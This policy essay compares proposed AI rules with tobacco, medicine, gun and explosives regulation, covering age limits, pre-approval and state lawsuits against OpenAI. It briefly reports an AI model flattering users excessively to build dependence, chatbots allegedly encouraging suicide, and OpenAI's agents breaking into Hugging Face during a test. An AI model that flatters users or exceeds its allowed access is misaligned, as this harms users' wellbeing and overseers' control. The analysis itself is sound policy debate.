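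A maker can avoid this test by showing that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one that was on sale in February 2007. The new product must either have the same characteristics or raise no different questions of public health. The older products need no authorisation, according to the Food and Drug Law Institute's article *Suggestions for Improvement of FDA Review of New Tobacco Products* (2023). So the cigarettes that had already killed millions of people stayed on sale, while a less harmful alternative had to wait for permission. The rule keeps new products from attracting non-smokers, but it also harms smokers who might have switched.

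The AI measure closest to premarket review of tobacco products is the proposed American AI Security Act, under which the NSA would examine powerful models before release. The two reviews use different tests. The NSA would look for capabilities that help attackers, and would not consider whether a chatbot made its users lonelier. A standard based on effects on the whole population, as in tobacco review, would cover both dangers. But an agency applying it to AI would have to weigh dependence against homework help and companionship, without a common measure such as years of life.

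The rule on modifications would cause more trouble for AI. If a developer updated its model every 60 days and each version needed a 180-day review, three versions would always be waiting and users would get every improvement six months late. Exempting small changes wouldn't solve the problem, because they can alter a chatbot's behaviour considerably. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the new version flattered users excessively. The company said its tests before release had looked good.

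The FDA has also missed its own deadline by a wide margin. Juul, an e-cigarette maker, applied for authorisation in July 2020. The agency ordered its products off the market in June 2022, a court paused the order a day later, and the FDA authorised them in July 2025. Juul kept selling them in the meantime. A start-up that needed permission before it could sell an AI model would have no income from that model while it waited.

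### Age limits, licences and bans by year of birth

Congress raised the federal minimum age for buying tobacco from 18 to 21 in 2019, after many towns and states had done so. In a 2020 study, Abigail Friedman and Rachel Wu estimated that local laws covering a whole metropolitan area reduced smoking among people aged 18 to 20 by about three percentage points. Needham, Massachusetts, raised its minimum age to 21 in 2005. Between 2006 and 2010, the share of its high school students who smoked fell from 13% to 7%, while the share in nearby communities fell from 15% to 12%. One explanation is that 18-year-olds could no longer buy cigarettes for younger classmates.

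Age limits on companion chatbots closely resemble age limits on tobacco sales. Both protect people at an age when they judge risks badly, and both require the seller to check ages. Chatbot limits place a greater burden on adults, however, because an online age check can leave a record, whereas a shop assistant who glances at an identity card keeps none. Age limits on tobacco may also have a more lasting benefit, because nearly nine in ten adults who smoke daily first tried a cigarette by the age of 18. Nobody knows whether people who avoid companion chatbots until adulthood will be less likely to depend on them later.

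Governments enforce age limits partly through retailers' licences, which they can take away from a shop that sells to children. According to Peterborough City Council's *Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026*, the new British law requires shops to have a licence to sell tobacco and vapes. Shopkeepers pay for a licence that benefits children. An app store or a company that hosts chatbots could work under a similar licence, and China's filing system for public chatbots comes close to one. The comparison doesn't extend to open-weight models, because someone who downloads one can run it without an app store or hosting company.

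Some governments have gone further and permanently banned tobacco sales to anyone born on or after a set date. New Zealand passed the first such national law in December 2022, covering people born from 2009 onwards. A new government repealed it in February 2024, before it took effect, citing the risk of a black market and counting on tax revenue from continued sales. The Maldives introduced a ban in November 2025 for people born from 2007 onwards. Unlike most tobacco laws, it forbids them to use tobacco as well as buy it.

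The UK's ban became law on 29 April 2026 and covers anyone born on or after 1 January 2009 (UK government, *Tobacco and Vapes Bill becomes law*, 2026). The law firm Lewis Silkin notes that shops seem to have until 1 January 2027 to comply, the day the oldest people covered turn 18. At the end of 2040, a shop will be able to sell cigarettes to a 32-year-old but not to a 31-year-old. The campaign group ASH forecasts that the law will protect about four million people in its first five years (*Historic smokefree generation law will protect 4 million young people*, 2026).

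By 2059, the British tobacco ban will cover 50-year-olds, and applying it to them will be difficult to defend except as hard paternalism. Its defenders can reply that nicotine addiction takes away smokers' choice. In a four-country survey published in 2004, about 90% of smokers said they would not start if they could live their lives again. No comparable survey shows that most chatbot users regret starting, and the GUARD Act, the strictest American proposal on companion chatbots, would let people use them from age 18.

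### Flavours, nicotine and warnings

The 2009 Act banned every flavour in cigarettes except tobacco and menthol, because sweet flavours attract children. Charles Courtemanche, Makayla Palmer and Michael Pesko estimated in 2017 that the ban made American adolescents about 17% less likely to smoke cigarettes. But cigars and pipe tobacco could still be flavoured, and adolescents became about a third more likely to smoke cigars and about 50% more likely to smoke pipes. The ban still reduced their overall tobacco use, but by less than it reduced their cigarette smoking.

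Adam's Law uses the same approach when it requires operators to keep chatbots from simulating romantic interest in children or flattering them excessively. It removes features that draw children in and leaves the rest of the product alone. This protects children but burdens operators and teenagers who like those features. The experience with cigars suggests that if such a rule covered only dedicated companion chatbots, some teenagers would turn to general-purpose ones.

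The FDA can also regulate how addictive cigarettes are, and in January 2025 it proposed a cap that would remove most of their nicotine. In a trial published in 2015, Eric Donny and colleagues randomly assigned 840 smokers to cigarettes with different nicotine levels. After six weeks, people given the lowest level smoked about 15 cigarettes a day, compared with about 21 for people given an ordinary level. Like Kirk and colleagues' trial of warm and reserved chatbots, this one supports changing a product's design while still letting people use it. But a chatbot's warmth would be harder to measure than a cigarette's nicotine, because an inspector would have to judge it from the chatbot's conversations.

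Warnings protect people who don't know a risk and put almost no burden on anyone else. American cigarette packs have carried them since 1966. Australia introduced larger pictorial warnings along with plain packaging in 2012, and a government review estimated that the changes had reduced the share of people who smoke by 0.55 percentage points by 2015, about a quarter of the total fall over the period. The effect is small, but in a population of 20 million it amounts to 110,000 people.

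The Washington Examiner opinion piece *AI needs a warning label before it's too late* calls for a prominent warning on AI products, like those on some medicines, covering false statements, scams and dangerous advice. Such a label would have to describe very different dangers, whereas a cigarette pack can state one well-established fact in three words. New York's reminder that a chatbot is a machine has the opposite weakness because it names no danger. A warning about unsafe medical answers would resemble a tobacco warning more closely.

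### Advertising, taxes and smoke-free places

Congress banned cigarette advertising on American radio and television starting in 1971. Comparisons between countries suggest that comprehensive advertising bans reduce smoking, while partial bans achieve little because companies move their spending to whatever remains legal. Advertising limits mainly protect young people, and the cost falls on tobacco companies and on publishers that lose advertising.

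The closest AI equivalent to limits on tobacco advertising may be the rule in Adam's Law that turns off a child's push notifications by default. Unlike a cigarette, a companion chatbot can advertise itself, for example by writing "I miss you" to a user who has not opened the app for two days. Rules against false safety claims are another parallel, and most of the state lawsuits against OpenAI concern such claims.

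Raising prices is among the best-supported ways to reduce smoking. The World Health Organization estimates that a 10% price rise reduces tobacco consumption by about 4% in rich countries, and young people usually respond more strongly. Smokers who don't quit pay more, and poorer smokers pay the largest share of their income. None of the chatbot laws in California, New York or Australia taxes use. A tax on subscriptions would miss people who use free versions, and a tax on time or words would discourage a student's revision as much as a lonely man's fifth hour of conversation. Adam's Law instead limits children's time by default.

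Smoke-free laws make smokers go outside to protect other people, especially bar and restaurant workers, so Mill's harm principle allows them. When England introduced its law in July 2007, emergency hospital admissions for heart attacks fell by 2.4%, or about 1,200 in the first year, after researchers allowed for the existing downward trend. Limits on AI models that help hackers also aim to protect other people, but they cannot work by keeping AI out of certain places, because a hacker can attack a hospital from anywhere. A school's ban on chatbots in classrooms does apply to a place, but it mainly protects the learning of the students who would have used them.

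| Tobacco tool | Nearest AI measure | Whom the AI measure protects | Who bears its cost | Does the resemblance hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premarket authorisation | Review under the American AI Security Act | Possible victims of attacks | Developers and waiting users | Partly; the test ignores harm to users, and models change too often |
| Minimum age | Age limits on companion chatbots | Minors | Minors who benefit, and adults who must prove their age | Largely, but checks intrude more on privacy |
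| Ban by year of birth | None | Nobody | Nobody | No |
| Retailer licence | China's filing rules for public chatbots | Users, and above all the state | Operators and users who lose answers | Partly; a licence cannot reach downloads |
| Flavour and nicotine limits | Adam's Law rules on romance and flattery | Minors | Operators, and teenagers who like the features | Largely, but officials cannot measure warmth easily |
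| Warnings | Reminders that a chatbot is a machine | Users who do not know the risk | Operators, slightly | Partly; the notice names no specific harm |
| Advertising limits | Notifications off by default for children | Minors | Operators | Largely |
| Taxes | None in force; time limits are the nearest | Minors | Minors who use chatbots for long periods | Weakly |
| Smoke-free places | Limits on models that help hackers | Owners and users of vulnerable systems | Developers and lawful users | In purpose only |

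### Where the products differ

The evidence against tobacco is far stronger than the evidence against AI chatbots. From 1951, Richard Doll and colleagues followed thousands of British doctors for 50 years. Men born between 1900 and 1930 who kept smoking died about ten years earlier on average than those who had never smoked, and men who quit at 40 regained about nine of those years. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, people who gave up AI became only slightly less lonely. Chatbot researchers may need much less than 50 years to settle some questions, because they can randomly assign people to use a chatbot, whereas nobody could ethically assign non-smokers to smoke.

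People who favour early limits can point out that Doll and Austin Bradford Hill linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, yet American cigarette packs had no warning until 1966. Waiting for proof led to more deaths. But the 1950 evidence showed a very large difference in risk, and chatbot studies have found no comparable difference for ordinary users. The history therefore supports modest precautions and better research now more than it supports a ban.

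Even light smoking is dangerous. A 2018 review led by Allan Hackshaw found that men who smoked one cigarette a day had nearly half the added risk of heart disease that men who smoked 20 had. Reducing use therefore helps much less than quitting, which is why tobacco control aims at zero. Nobody has found harm from light chatbot use, such as asking two routine work questions a day. The possible harms to users depend on how long they talk, what they talk about and their state of mind, so limits on time and design fit the evidence better than a limit on access.

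Chatbots also give most users something they would miss, such as help with a tax return. Cigarettes offer no such practical help, and part of the pleasure smokers get from them is relief from withdrawal. An agency that took cigarettes off the market would inconvenience smokers but do most of them lasting good. If it removed general-purpose chatbots, it might take something useful from hundreds of users for each one it protected.

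Tobacco mostly kills the people who use it. Smoking kills about 480,000 Americans a year, and about 41,000 of them die from other people's smoke. The balance is almost the reverse for the most capable AI models, which governments restricted in 2026 mainly because of what users might do to other people. Tobacco is therefore a better guide to regulating companion chatbots than to regulating models that can attack hospital networks.

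Tobacco and model weights also differ in how they are supplied. A pack-a-day smoker needs 365 packs a year, and every purchase gives the state another chance to tax, refuse or inspect. Smugglers need factories, lorries and warehouses. Even so, Chinese disposable vapes without FDA authorisation are widely sold in American shops. A person who wants a model's weights needs to download them only once, and can then keep using them and copy them for others at almost no cost. Only hosted access resembles tobacco retail, because the user must return to the seller for each use.

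Hosted chatbots also differ from cigarettes because the seller can change the product after the sale. OpenAI, for example, could replace an overly flattering version of GPT-4o for all its users at once. This weakens the case for a long review before each release and strengthens the case for monitoring afterwards, though a company could make a safe chatbot less safe just as quickly.

Free speech protections have limited only peripheral parts of tobacco control. In 2001 the Supreme Court struck down Massachusetts' rules against outdoor tobacco advertising near schools, and in 2012 an appeals court rejected the FDA's first set of pictorial warnings. Bans on selling to minors raised no free speech problem. A rule about what a chatbot may say concerns words that people want to read, so a court might examine it as closely as the Supreme Court examined the advertising rules.

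### Whether AI faces a "Big Tobacco" moment

On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Five days later, Politico's *The lawsuits that could give AI its 'Big Tobacco' moment* (Mak, 2026) compared the suit with those that almost every state brought against tobacco companies in the 1990s, which ended in multibillion-dollar settlements and limits on marketing. Matthew Bergman, who represents families in social media and chatbot cases, told Politico that an attorney general has legal authority to act for the whole population, while his own suits concern particular people.

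Bergman's distinction was important for tobacco. Between 1954 and 1994 smokers and their families filed about 800 claims, and the companies paid no damages that survived an appeal. The companies outspent the claimants and persuaded juries that smokers had known the risk and chosen to take it. In 1994 Mississippi sued over its own spending on sick smokers under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for poor people. This avoided the companies' defence, because the state had not chosen to take the risk.

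The other change came from the companies' files. In discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant documents, Minnesota obtained tens of millions of pages from the industry. Leaked papers had already shown that the chief lawyer of the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in 1963 that it was in the business of selling an addictive drug. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies had told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. After these disclosures, the companies could no longer easily argue that smokers had known as much as they did.

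In November 1998 the largest tobacco companies reached the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states, after settling separately with the other four. They agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, to give up billboards and cartoon characters in their advertising, and to keep their litigation documents public. They raised prices by 45 cents a pack the same day. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Suits Could Reshape Industry, Not Just Profits* (2026) explains that the payments depended on future sales, so smokers paid much of the cost, and that cigarettes hardly changed. The share of high school students who smoked fell from 36.4% in 1997 to 21.9% in 2003, though taxes and public campaigns also contributed.

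Advocates sometimes credit the tobacco lawsuits with too much. *New Addiction Lawsuits May Be Best Bet to Tame Big AI*, by Frances and Grunschlag, says that a $200 billion judgment reduced the tobacco industry's power and that adult smoking dropped from 43% to 12%. But smoking had been falling since the mid-1960s and was already down to about 24% in 1998, so roughly three-fifths of the drop came before that year's settlement. Bloomberg Law's *Why Social Media Litigation Will Change the Game* (2026) argues that the lawsuits' most important effect was cultural, because they made the industry a pariah.

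The AI cases have begun to look similar in form. The California courts coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI in February 2026, according to the National Law Review. On 14 October eight more states sued the company. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found long identical passages in the complaints, which the same lawyers had helped prepare. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe without good grounds. They cite encouragement of suicide and violence, dangerous medical advice, and a flattering manner that they say the company uses to build dependence. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa added a claim over its testing of autonomous agents. Counting Florida's earlier suit, nine state courts will consider many of the same questions in parallel.

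To repeat the tobacco result, the states would have to show that OpenAI knew more than it told users. The Next Web's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (2026) treats this as the main parallel, because the dangers of smoking were already widely known by the 1990s and the scandal was what the companies had concealed. The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings, and Bernard and Hendrix report that the newer complaints rely on whistleblowers. These allegations are unproven, and internal documents could either support them or show that OpenAI tried to measure the risk and misjudged it.

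The states may not need to prove as much about causation as a bereaved family does. Male smokers are about 25 times as likely to get lung cancer as men who have never smoked, so about 24 of every 25 cases among them are due to smoking. A smoker with lung cancer can therefore easily show that smoking probably caused it. If heavy chatbot use raised the risk of suicide by 20%, a figure invented for illustration, only about one in six suicides among heavy users would be due to the chatbot. Statistics alone would then leave each family well short of the "more likely than not" standard that a civil court requires. A state could still claim for the harm to the population, and a claim of deception may not require proof of any particular injury. Families do have chat transcripts, which are far better evidence about a person's last months than a cigarette packet.

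Companies can reasonably respond that tobacco suits were about a product that harms nearly everyone who uses it for long, whereas hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT and the lawsuits over it are drawn from the most tragic cases. Some people in crisis will die after using any popular service. Companies can also challenge the comparison with the tobacco industry's concealment, because OpenAI published its own estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal intent, and cigarette makers volunteered nothing similar. Critics can reply that OpenAI published the figure only after Adam Raine's parents had sued.

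The law may favour the companies too. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, cites a gambling-addiction suit that a federal court in New York dismissed in December 2025 because state law required a physical injury. Mondaq also regards it as an open question whether chatbots are products or services. The Next Web goes too far in saying that courts have already rejected the argument that they are services, because the best-known ruling, in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI, was preliminary. In suits over a mass shooting in Canada, OpenAI argues that it does not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about violent threats (Field 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). Such a duty might require it to read far more of its users' private conversations.

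Social media companies have relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields websites from liability for what their users post. AI companies lack this protection because a chatbot writes its own replies. Jane Bambauer, a law professor, told Politico that a person harmed by a chatbot has nobody to sue except the company. The plaintiff must still prove the case.

Meta's settlement with the states on 26 August 2026 may be a better guide for AI than the 1998 tobacco settlement because Meta, unlike the cigarette makers, has to change its product. The states accused the company of designing Instagram and Facebook to make children use them compulsively, and it settled about a week after the trial began. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), Meta will pay up to $17 billion over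 ten years, limit users under 18 to two hours a day and block them overnight unless a parent agrees, and accept an independent auditor. A judge has since approved the deal, according to News Anyway's *Meta Teen Social Media Settlement Brings Platform Overhaul and $17bn Penalty* (2026). But even the full penalty averages $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue, which Arab News' *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with US states* puts at $201 billion. Florida refused to join because it thought the terms were too weak.

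A similar deal with OpenAI could protect teenagers throughout the country without an act of Congress. But it would let a few attorneys general and one company's lawyers write rules that legislators had debated and not passed. It could also hurt competition. The states backed the 1998 agreement with laws that made cigarette companies outside the settlement pay into escrow, partly to stop them from undercutting those that had signed. If AI settlements imposed matching costs on every chatbot provider, OpenAI could afford them much more easily than a small host that offers open-weight models.

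## Comparison with medicines, guns and other licensed goods

Tobacco regulation is a poor guide to regulating models that help people attack others, or weights that anyone can copy. Governments have dealt with parts of both problems with other goods. They make companies test medicines before sale, register everyone who handles addictive drugs, and require sellers to check people who buy guns or explosive chemicals. The United States also spent decades trying to keep strong encryption software from leaving the country. The table describes American rules, except for explosives.

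| Goods | Who needs a licence | What they must show | Who may supply the customer | How officials withdraw the product or its seller | Who gains, and who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | The maker, for each product, and the pharmacy | Safety and effectiveness for a stated use | Licensed pharmacies, often only on prescription | The maker recalls it, or the FDA withdraws approval | Patients gain; makers pay, and patients wait |
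| Controlled drugs | Every maker, distributor, pharmacy and prescriber | A legitimate purpose, secure storage and exact records | Registered pharmacies and doctors | The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) suspends a handler's registration | Possible addicts gain; patients in pain and researchers pay |
| Firearms | Anyone in the business of making or selling guns | That the buyer has passed a background check | Licensed dealers and, in many states, private owners | Officials can revoke a dealer's licence, but no federal agency can order a recall | Possible victims gain; dealers and buyers pay |
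| Explosives precursors (EU) | Members of the public who want strong concentrations | A legitimate need and no worrying record | Any seller that checks its buyers | Authorities revoke the buyer's licence and seize the chemicals | Possible victims gain; hobbyists and shops pay |
| Strong encryption, until 2000 | Exporters | That the sale would not harm national security | Licensed exporters abroad, and anyone at home | No means existed | Intelligence agencies gained; foreign users and American software firms paid |

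### Testing medicines for a stated use

Under a 1906 law, US federal officials could act against a medicine only after it went on sale. In 1937 a company sold a liquid form of a common drug for throat infections after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained a poison used in antifreeze. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating frontier AI, more than 100 people died before the FDA had retrieved the remaining stock. Congress then required companies to submit evidence of safety, but a medicine could still go on sale if the agency did not object within 60 days. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress required the agency's approval before a medicine could go on sale and extended the deadline for its decision to 180 days. Congress also required proof that a medicine works.

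*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes the process that grew out of these laws. The maker tests a substance on animals, then on healthy people to see whether it is toxic. Two further phases test whether it is safe and effective in patients. The agency follows the trials and bases its decision on an enormous file of results. It can later require more trials, change the label or remove the medicine from the market.

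The FDA approves a medicine for stated uses (indications). The maker may promote it only for those uses, though doctors may prescribe it for others. This approach suits a chatbot sold for one purpose, such as treating depression, because the company can test it by enrolling patients and measuring their symptoms. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) concludes that FDA-style rules fit finished applications best, because the regulator can check safety and effectiveness for a known use.

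Many companies avoid such checks. The Progressive's *The AI Race is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026) explains that mental health chatbots often reach people as "wellness" tools, without the scrutiny patients would expect. The article argues for a broader legal definition of medical devices and cites a study in which a language model underestimated the urgency of 52% of medical emergencies in a structured test. A broader definition would protect patients, but small companies would have to pay for trials and some users would lose a cheap source of support.

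A general-purpose AI model has no single intended use. A bookkeeper might use it for invoices, her son for homework, and a neighbour to ask about chest pain. An agency could test the model on each of these, but it could not list every use in advance. When a medicine is used for a purpose it wasn't approved for, a doctor usually judges whether that use makes sense. Nobody makes that judgment for these users.

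The statistics of drug trials don't transfer well either. If 3,000 patients take a medicine and none suffers liver failure, the true rate is probably below one in 1,000. If testers send Heron 3,000 ordinary questions and get no dangerous reply, they can conclude that such replies to ordinary questions are probably just as rare. But a hacker searches for a wording that works, then reuses it and shares it. Carpenter and Ezell add that researchers have decades of data on how drugs damage the liver, while frontier models may pose dangers that nobody has yet imagined. They compare this with the stress tests that American regulators ran on financial institutions before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

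A medicine also stays the same after approval, while developers keep changing their models. The FDA partly addresses this problem for medical devices that contain AI. A maker can describe planned changes in its application, along with how it will test them, and then make those changes without applying again. This works when the maker knows what it will change, for example when it retrains a program that reads X-rays on scans from more hospitals. Heron's developer could not describe every skill that the next round of training might add. The question is still open even for devices. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported that the FDA received hundreds of comments on how it should treat generative AI.

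### What happens after approval

The FDA has much less influence once a product is on sale, according to the AI Now Institute. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the agency approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. Withdrawing a drug can also be slow. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011 on early evidence. A larger trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023.

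A company has a stronger reason to cooperate before approval than after, because it earns nothing from a product until the agency approves it. Carpenter and Ezell point out that even a profitable drug company wants to keep the regulator's trust, since most of its future income depends on new products. The same would be true of AI developers, which replace their models every few months.

Doctors and insurers provide a second check, because they can refuse to prescribe or pay for a medicine they consider useless. The AI Now Institute thinks AI needs more checks of this kind. Large customers could provide some of them, although the bookkeeper has no large buyer acting for her. A hospital group that refused to buy Heron without independent test results would protect its patients, and the developer would pay for the tests.

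### Whether AI needs its own FDA

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, wants companies to convince a regulator that a model is safe before they release it. Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* quotes him as saying that a drug maker must do "about $1 billion worth of work" to persuade the FDA, and that AI should face at least as much. His figure is close to a 2020 estimate by Olivier Wouters and colleagues, who put the median cost of developing a new medicine at $985 million, including failures. According to Libnanews' *AI*, Hinton would like an international authority to compare a model's expected benefits with the damage it might do.

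Other supporters stress the need for independent oversight. Hatheway's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026) contrasts drug trials, which follow a framework set by the FDA, with AI tests that companies run in private. But it reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go to private companies, so an agency would struggle to find experts without industry ties. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* argues that developers have already broken their voluntary commitments.

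*Certified Safe* has the most detailed plan, based on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. A developer would need permission to train any model that uses more than a set amount of computation. During training, the regulator would write a list of requirements, and the developer would plan an experiment to test each one. The developer could release the model only after passing every experiment, and would have continuing duties afterwards. Starting before training matters because a model can do damage before anyone sells it. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, which a rule about sales would not have covered. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that developers might secretly use unapproved models internally, and that nobody yet has a reliable list of requirements or experiments to test them.

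As evidence for the FAA's approach, *Certified Safe* notes that American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and the proposal's publication in 2024, despite more than ten million flights a year. That count leaves out two Boeing 737 MAX crashes abroad, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. The FAA had certified the plane in 2017 after delegating much of the work to Boeing. Certification can fail when the regulator depends on the company's own engineers, and an AI agency would probably have to depend even more on engineers at the companies it regulates.

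Opponents of pre-approval doubt that models belong in the same category as drugs. Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, calls models information products, closer to software or publishing, and notes that the United States has long rejected government approval of publications. He also warns that officials could reshape or delay models for political reasons. He contrasts model development cycles of a few months with aircraft reviews that take five to nine years. He would rather the government increase funding for CAISI, its AI testing centre, and have companies work with it voluntarily.

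The events of June 2026 divided the opponents of strict controls. In *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) says that an FDA-style process would be deeply flawed and open to political abuse, but that the informal system might be worse. An agency created by Congress would at least have to give reasons, hear appeals and stay within its legal powers. He wants Congress to pass rules that cover only significant risks.

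*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) goes further and calls for a permanent review agency. Critics expect AI companies to gain control of such an agency. Rasser replies that the absence of an agency already allows this. He reports that the June shutdown began with a warning from Amazon, whose chief executive passed its researchers' findings to the Treasury Secretary. Amazon sells Anthropic's models and also builds its own. An agency would have had to check the warning before acting on it. Rasser's argument shows that the informal system is vulnerable to industry influence, but an agency could be too if it relied on the same companies for staff and information.

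Some proposals would have a body outside the government vet AI models. In July, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would do this with input from industry. The idea is modeled on FINRA, a private body that American stockbrokers fund and must join. FINRA writes rules for its members and fines those who break them, under a federal agency's supervision. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, also prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator that the White House controls. Such a body could hire experts at industry salaries, but its members would pay for it, and the largest might gain the most influence over the rules.

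Carpenter and Ezell think the conditions for FDA-style approval may not yet exist for AI, mainly because officials can't enforce strict testing or measure catastrophic risk. But the FDA took most of a century to develop its methods, and lighter rules, such as requiring incident reports, could produce the knowledge that stricter rules need. They acknowledge that learning by experience is risky because the first serious accident might be hard to recover from.

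### The cost of slow approval and of easy approval

Drug regulation offers the best evidence of what happens when an agency is too strict or too lenient. Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law had reduced the number of new medicines by more than half. Part of the fall probably had other causes, since fewer new medicines appeared in other countries too. In the 1970s, American patients waited years for some beta-blockers, heart drugs that European doctors already used.

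Lenient regulation can also cause harm. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks. David Graham, a scientist at the agency, and colleagues estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers and decide faster. In 2008, Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster access to medicines had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety had caused the loss of at most 56,000. This suggests that paying for more reviewers is better than making everyone wait. But the AI Now Institute warns that the fees have given drug companies leverage over the FDA, because the agency must account to them for its budget.

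The balance could be different for AI. The FDA aims to decide on an ordinary new drug about ten months after accepting the application. If open models trail closed ones by about four months, as Epoch AI estimated, a ten-month review of Heron would end about six months after people could download a comparable model. Faster drug reviews helped patients partly because nobody could lawfully sell them a copy of the drug during the review.

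Vioxx stayed on sale for five years while evidence of harm accumulated, but a host can withdraw a flawed model within hours. The caution of drug regulation is therefore easier to justify for published weights, which cannot be recalled, than for hosted models, though it would delay researchers and small firms that need their own copy.

### Controlled drugs and registered handlers

Some medicines are dangerous mainly because people misuse them or pass them on. Under the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, the United States sorts such drugs into five schedules by their potential for abuse and their medical value. Schedule I includes heroin, which has no accepted medical use in the country. Schedule II includes morphine and fentanyl, which doctors may prescribe under strict conditions.

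Everyone who handles controlled drugs professionally must register with the DEA, but patients need only a prescription. Makers and distributors must record each transfer, count their stock, report thefts and flag suspicious orders. The agency can suspend a registration immediately if it sees an imminent danger to the public.

Restricted access programmes such as Anthropic's already resemble this system, except that a company decides who may take part. If a government ran one, hosts would act like pharmacies, checking, for example, that a customer was a hospital's security team, keeping records and reporting unusual requests. This would protect the owners of vulnerable systems. Independent researchers might be burdened most, since scientists who study Schedule I drugs have long complained about the extra registration and delay.

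Registration also fails when registered companies profit from ignoring misuse. From 2006 to 2012, companies shipped about 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills to American pharmacies. In 2017 the distributor McKesson paid $150 million to settle claims that it had failed to report suspicious orders. A company that hosts an AI model and charges for every request would have the same conflict of interest.

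Records can reveal the theft of pills because a missing pill leaves a gap in the count. If a registered hospital held Heron's weights and an employee copied them, the hospital would still have its own copy and its records would balance. Hosted access avoids this problem because the hospital uses the model without holding the weights.

### Gun dealers and buyer checks

American gun law mostly regulates buyers. Anyone in the business of selling guns needs a federal licence and must have the buyer's name checked against records of people barred from owning guns, such as those with serious criminal convictions. The check hardly covers what the buyer intends to do with the gun.

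If the FBI has not answered a background check within three business days, a gun dealer may complete the sale. In 2015 a man whose record should have barred him bought a pistol this way and killed nine people at a church in Charleston, South Carolina. The American AI Security Act would create a similar risk by treating a late review of a model as approval. Requiring an answer before every sale would instead make lawful buyers wait when the government is late.

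Private owners can sell guns without a federal licence. In a 2015 survey, 22% of Americans who had acquired a gun in the previous two years reported doing so without a background check. Customer checks at the largest AI hosts would have a similar gap if small or foreign hosts skipped them.

Customer checks would probably work better for hosted models than for guns, because a gun dealer sees the buyer once while a host sees every request. The host can refuse a customer who passed the check but later asks for help breaking into a hospital. This monitoring would also reduce privacy for customers with harmless requests, such as a bookkeeper.

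Mark MacCarthy uses guns to answer the claim that nobody can control published weights. In Tech Policy Press, he writes that governments around the world have banned guns "to the great improvement of public safety", although some criminals still have them. Australia, the best-known example, banned most semi-automatic rifles and bought back about 650,000 guns after a gunman killed 35 people in 1996. Simon Chapman and colleagues counted 13 mass shootings in the 18 years before the ban and none in the 20 years after. But deaths that did not involve guns also fell, so the researchers could not say how much of the wider decline in gun deaths was due to the law.

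The comparison supports MacCarthy's point that a ban can help even if some people get around it, but a government can collect and destroy rifles, which reduces the number in the country. Gun designs are a closer comparison to model weights. In May 2013 a Texas group published files for making a plastic pistol on a 3D printer. Within days, the State Department ordered the group to take them down, but people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times, and copies spread to file-sharing sites. Few people seem to have used the files at first, because cheap printers made poor guns, so the equipment seems to have been a stronger barrier than the order, as it is with the largest AI models.

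### Chemicals that can become explosives

Hydrogen peroxide is used to bleach hair and clean wounds, but concentrated forms can be used to make bombs. Since 2021, EU rules have barred the public from buying it at concentrations above 12% without a licence. Each country may choose whether to offer licences, which can cover concentrations up to 35%. Professionals may buy it, but sellers must ask about their trade. Shops and online marketplaces must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours.

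These rules suit AI better than gun law does in one respect, because the chemicals, like hacking skills, have many legitimate uses. The concentration limit works like a capability threshold: anyone can buy weak products, but only people who can explain why they need strong ones can get them. This inconveniences hobbyists somewhat to protect possible bombing victims. A threshold for Heron would be much harder to set. A laboratory can measure a chemical's concentration exactly, and diluting the chemical makes it safe, but a model's dangerous skills are harder to measure, and someone can increase them after release by training the model further.

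Checks on a buyer's line of business can also fail. Anders Breivik registered a farm and bought tonnes of fertiliser as a farmer before he killed eight people with a bomb in Oslo in 2011. A list of approved AI customers would have the same weakness if an attacker could set up a plausible security firm.

An unusually large purchase can still be a warning sign, because a bomb needs far more fertiliser than a garden does. A company that hosts a model can see a similar sign when it receives thousands of requests that probe one hospital's network. Downloading a model's weights gives no such sign, because a bookkeeper and an attacker each download the same files once.

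### Encryption and code that had already spread

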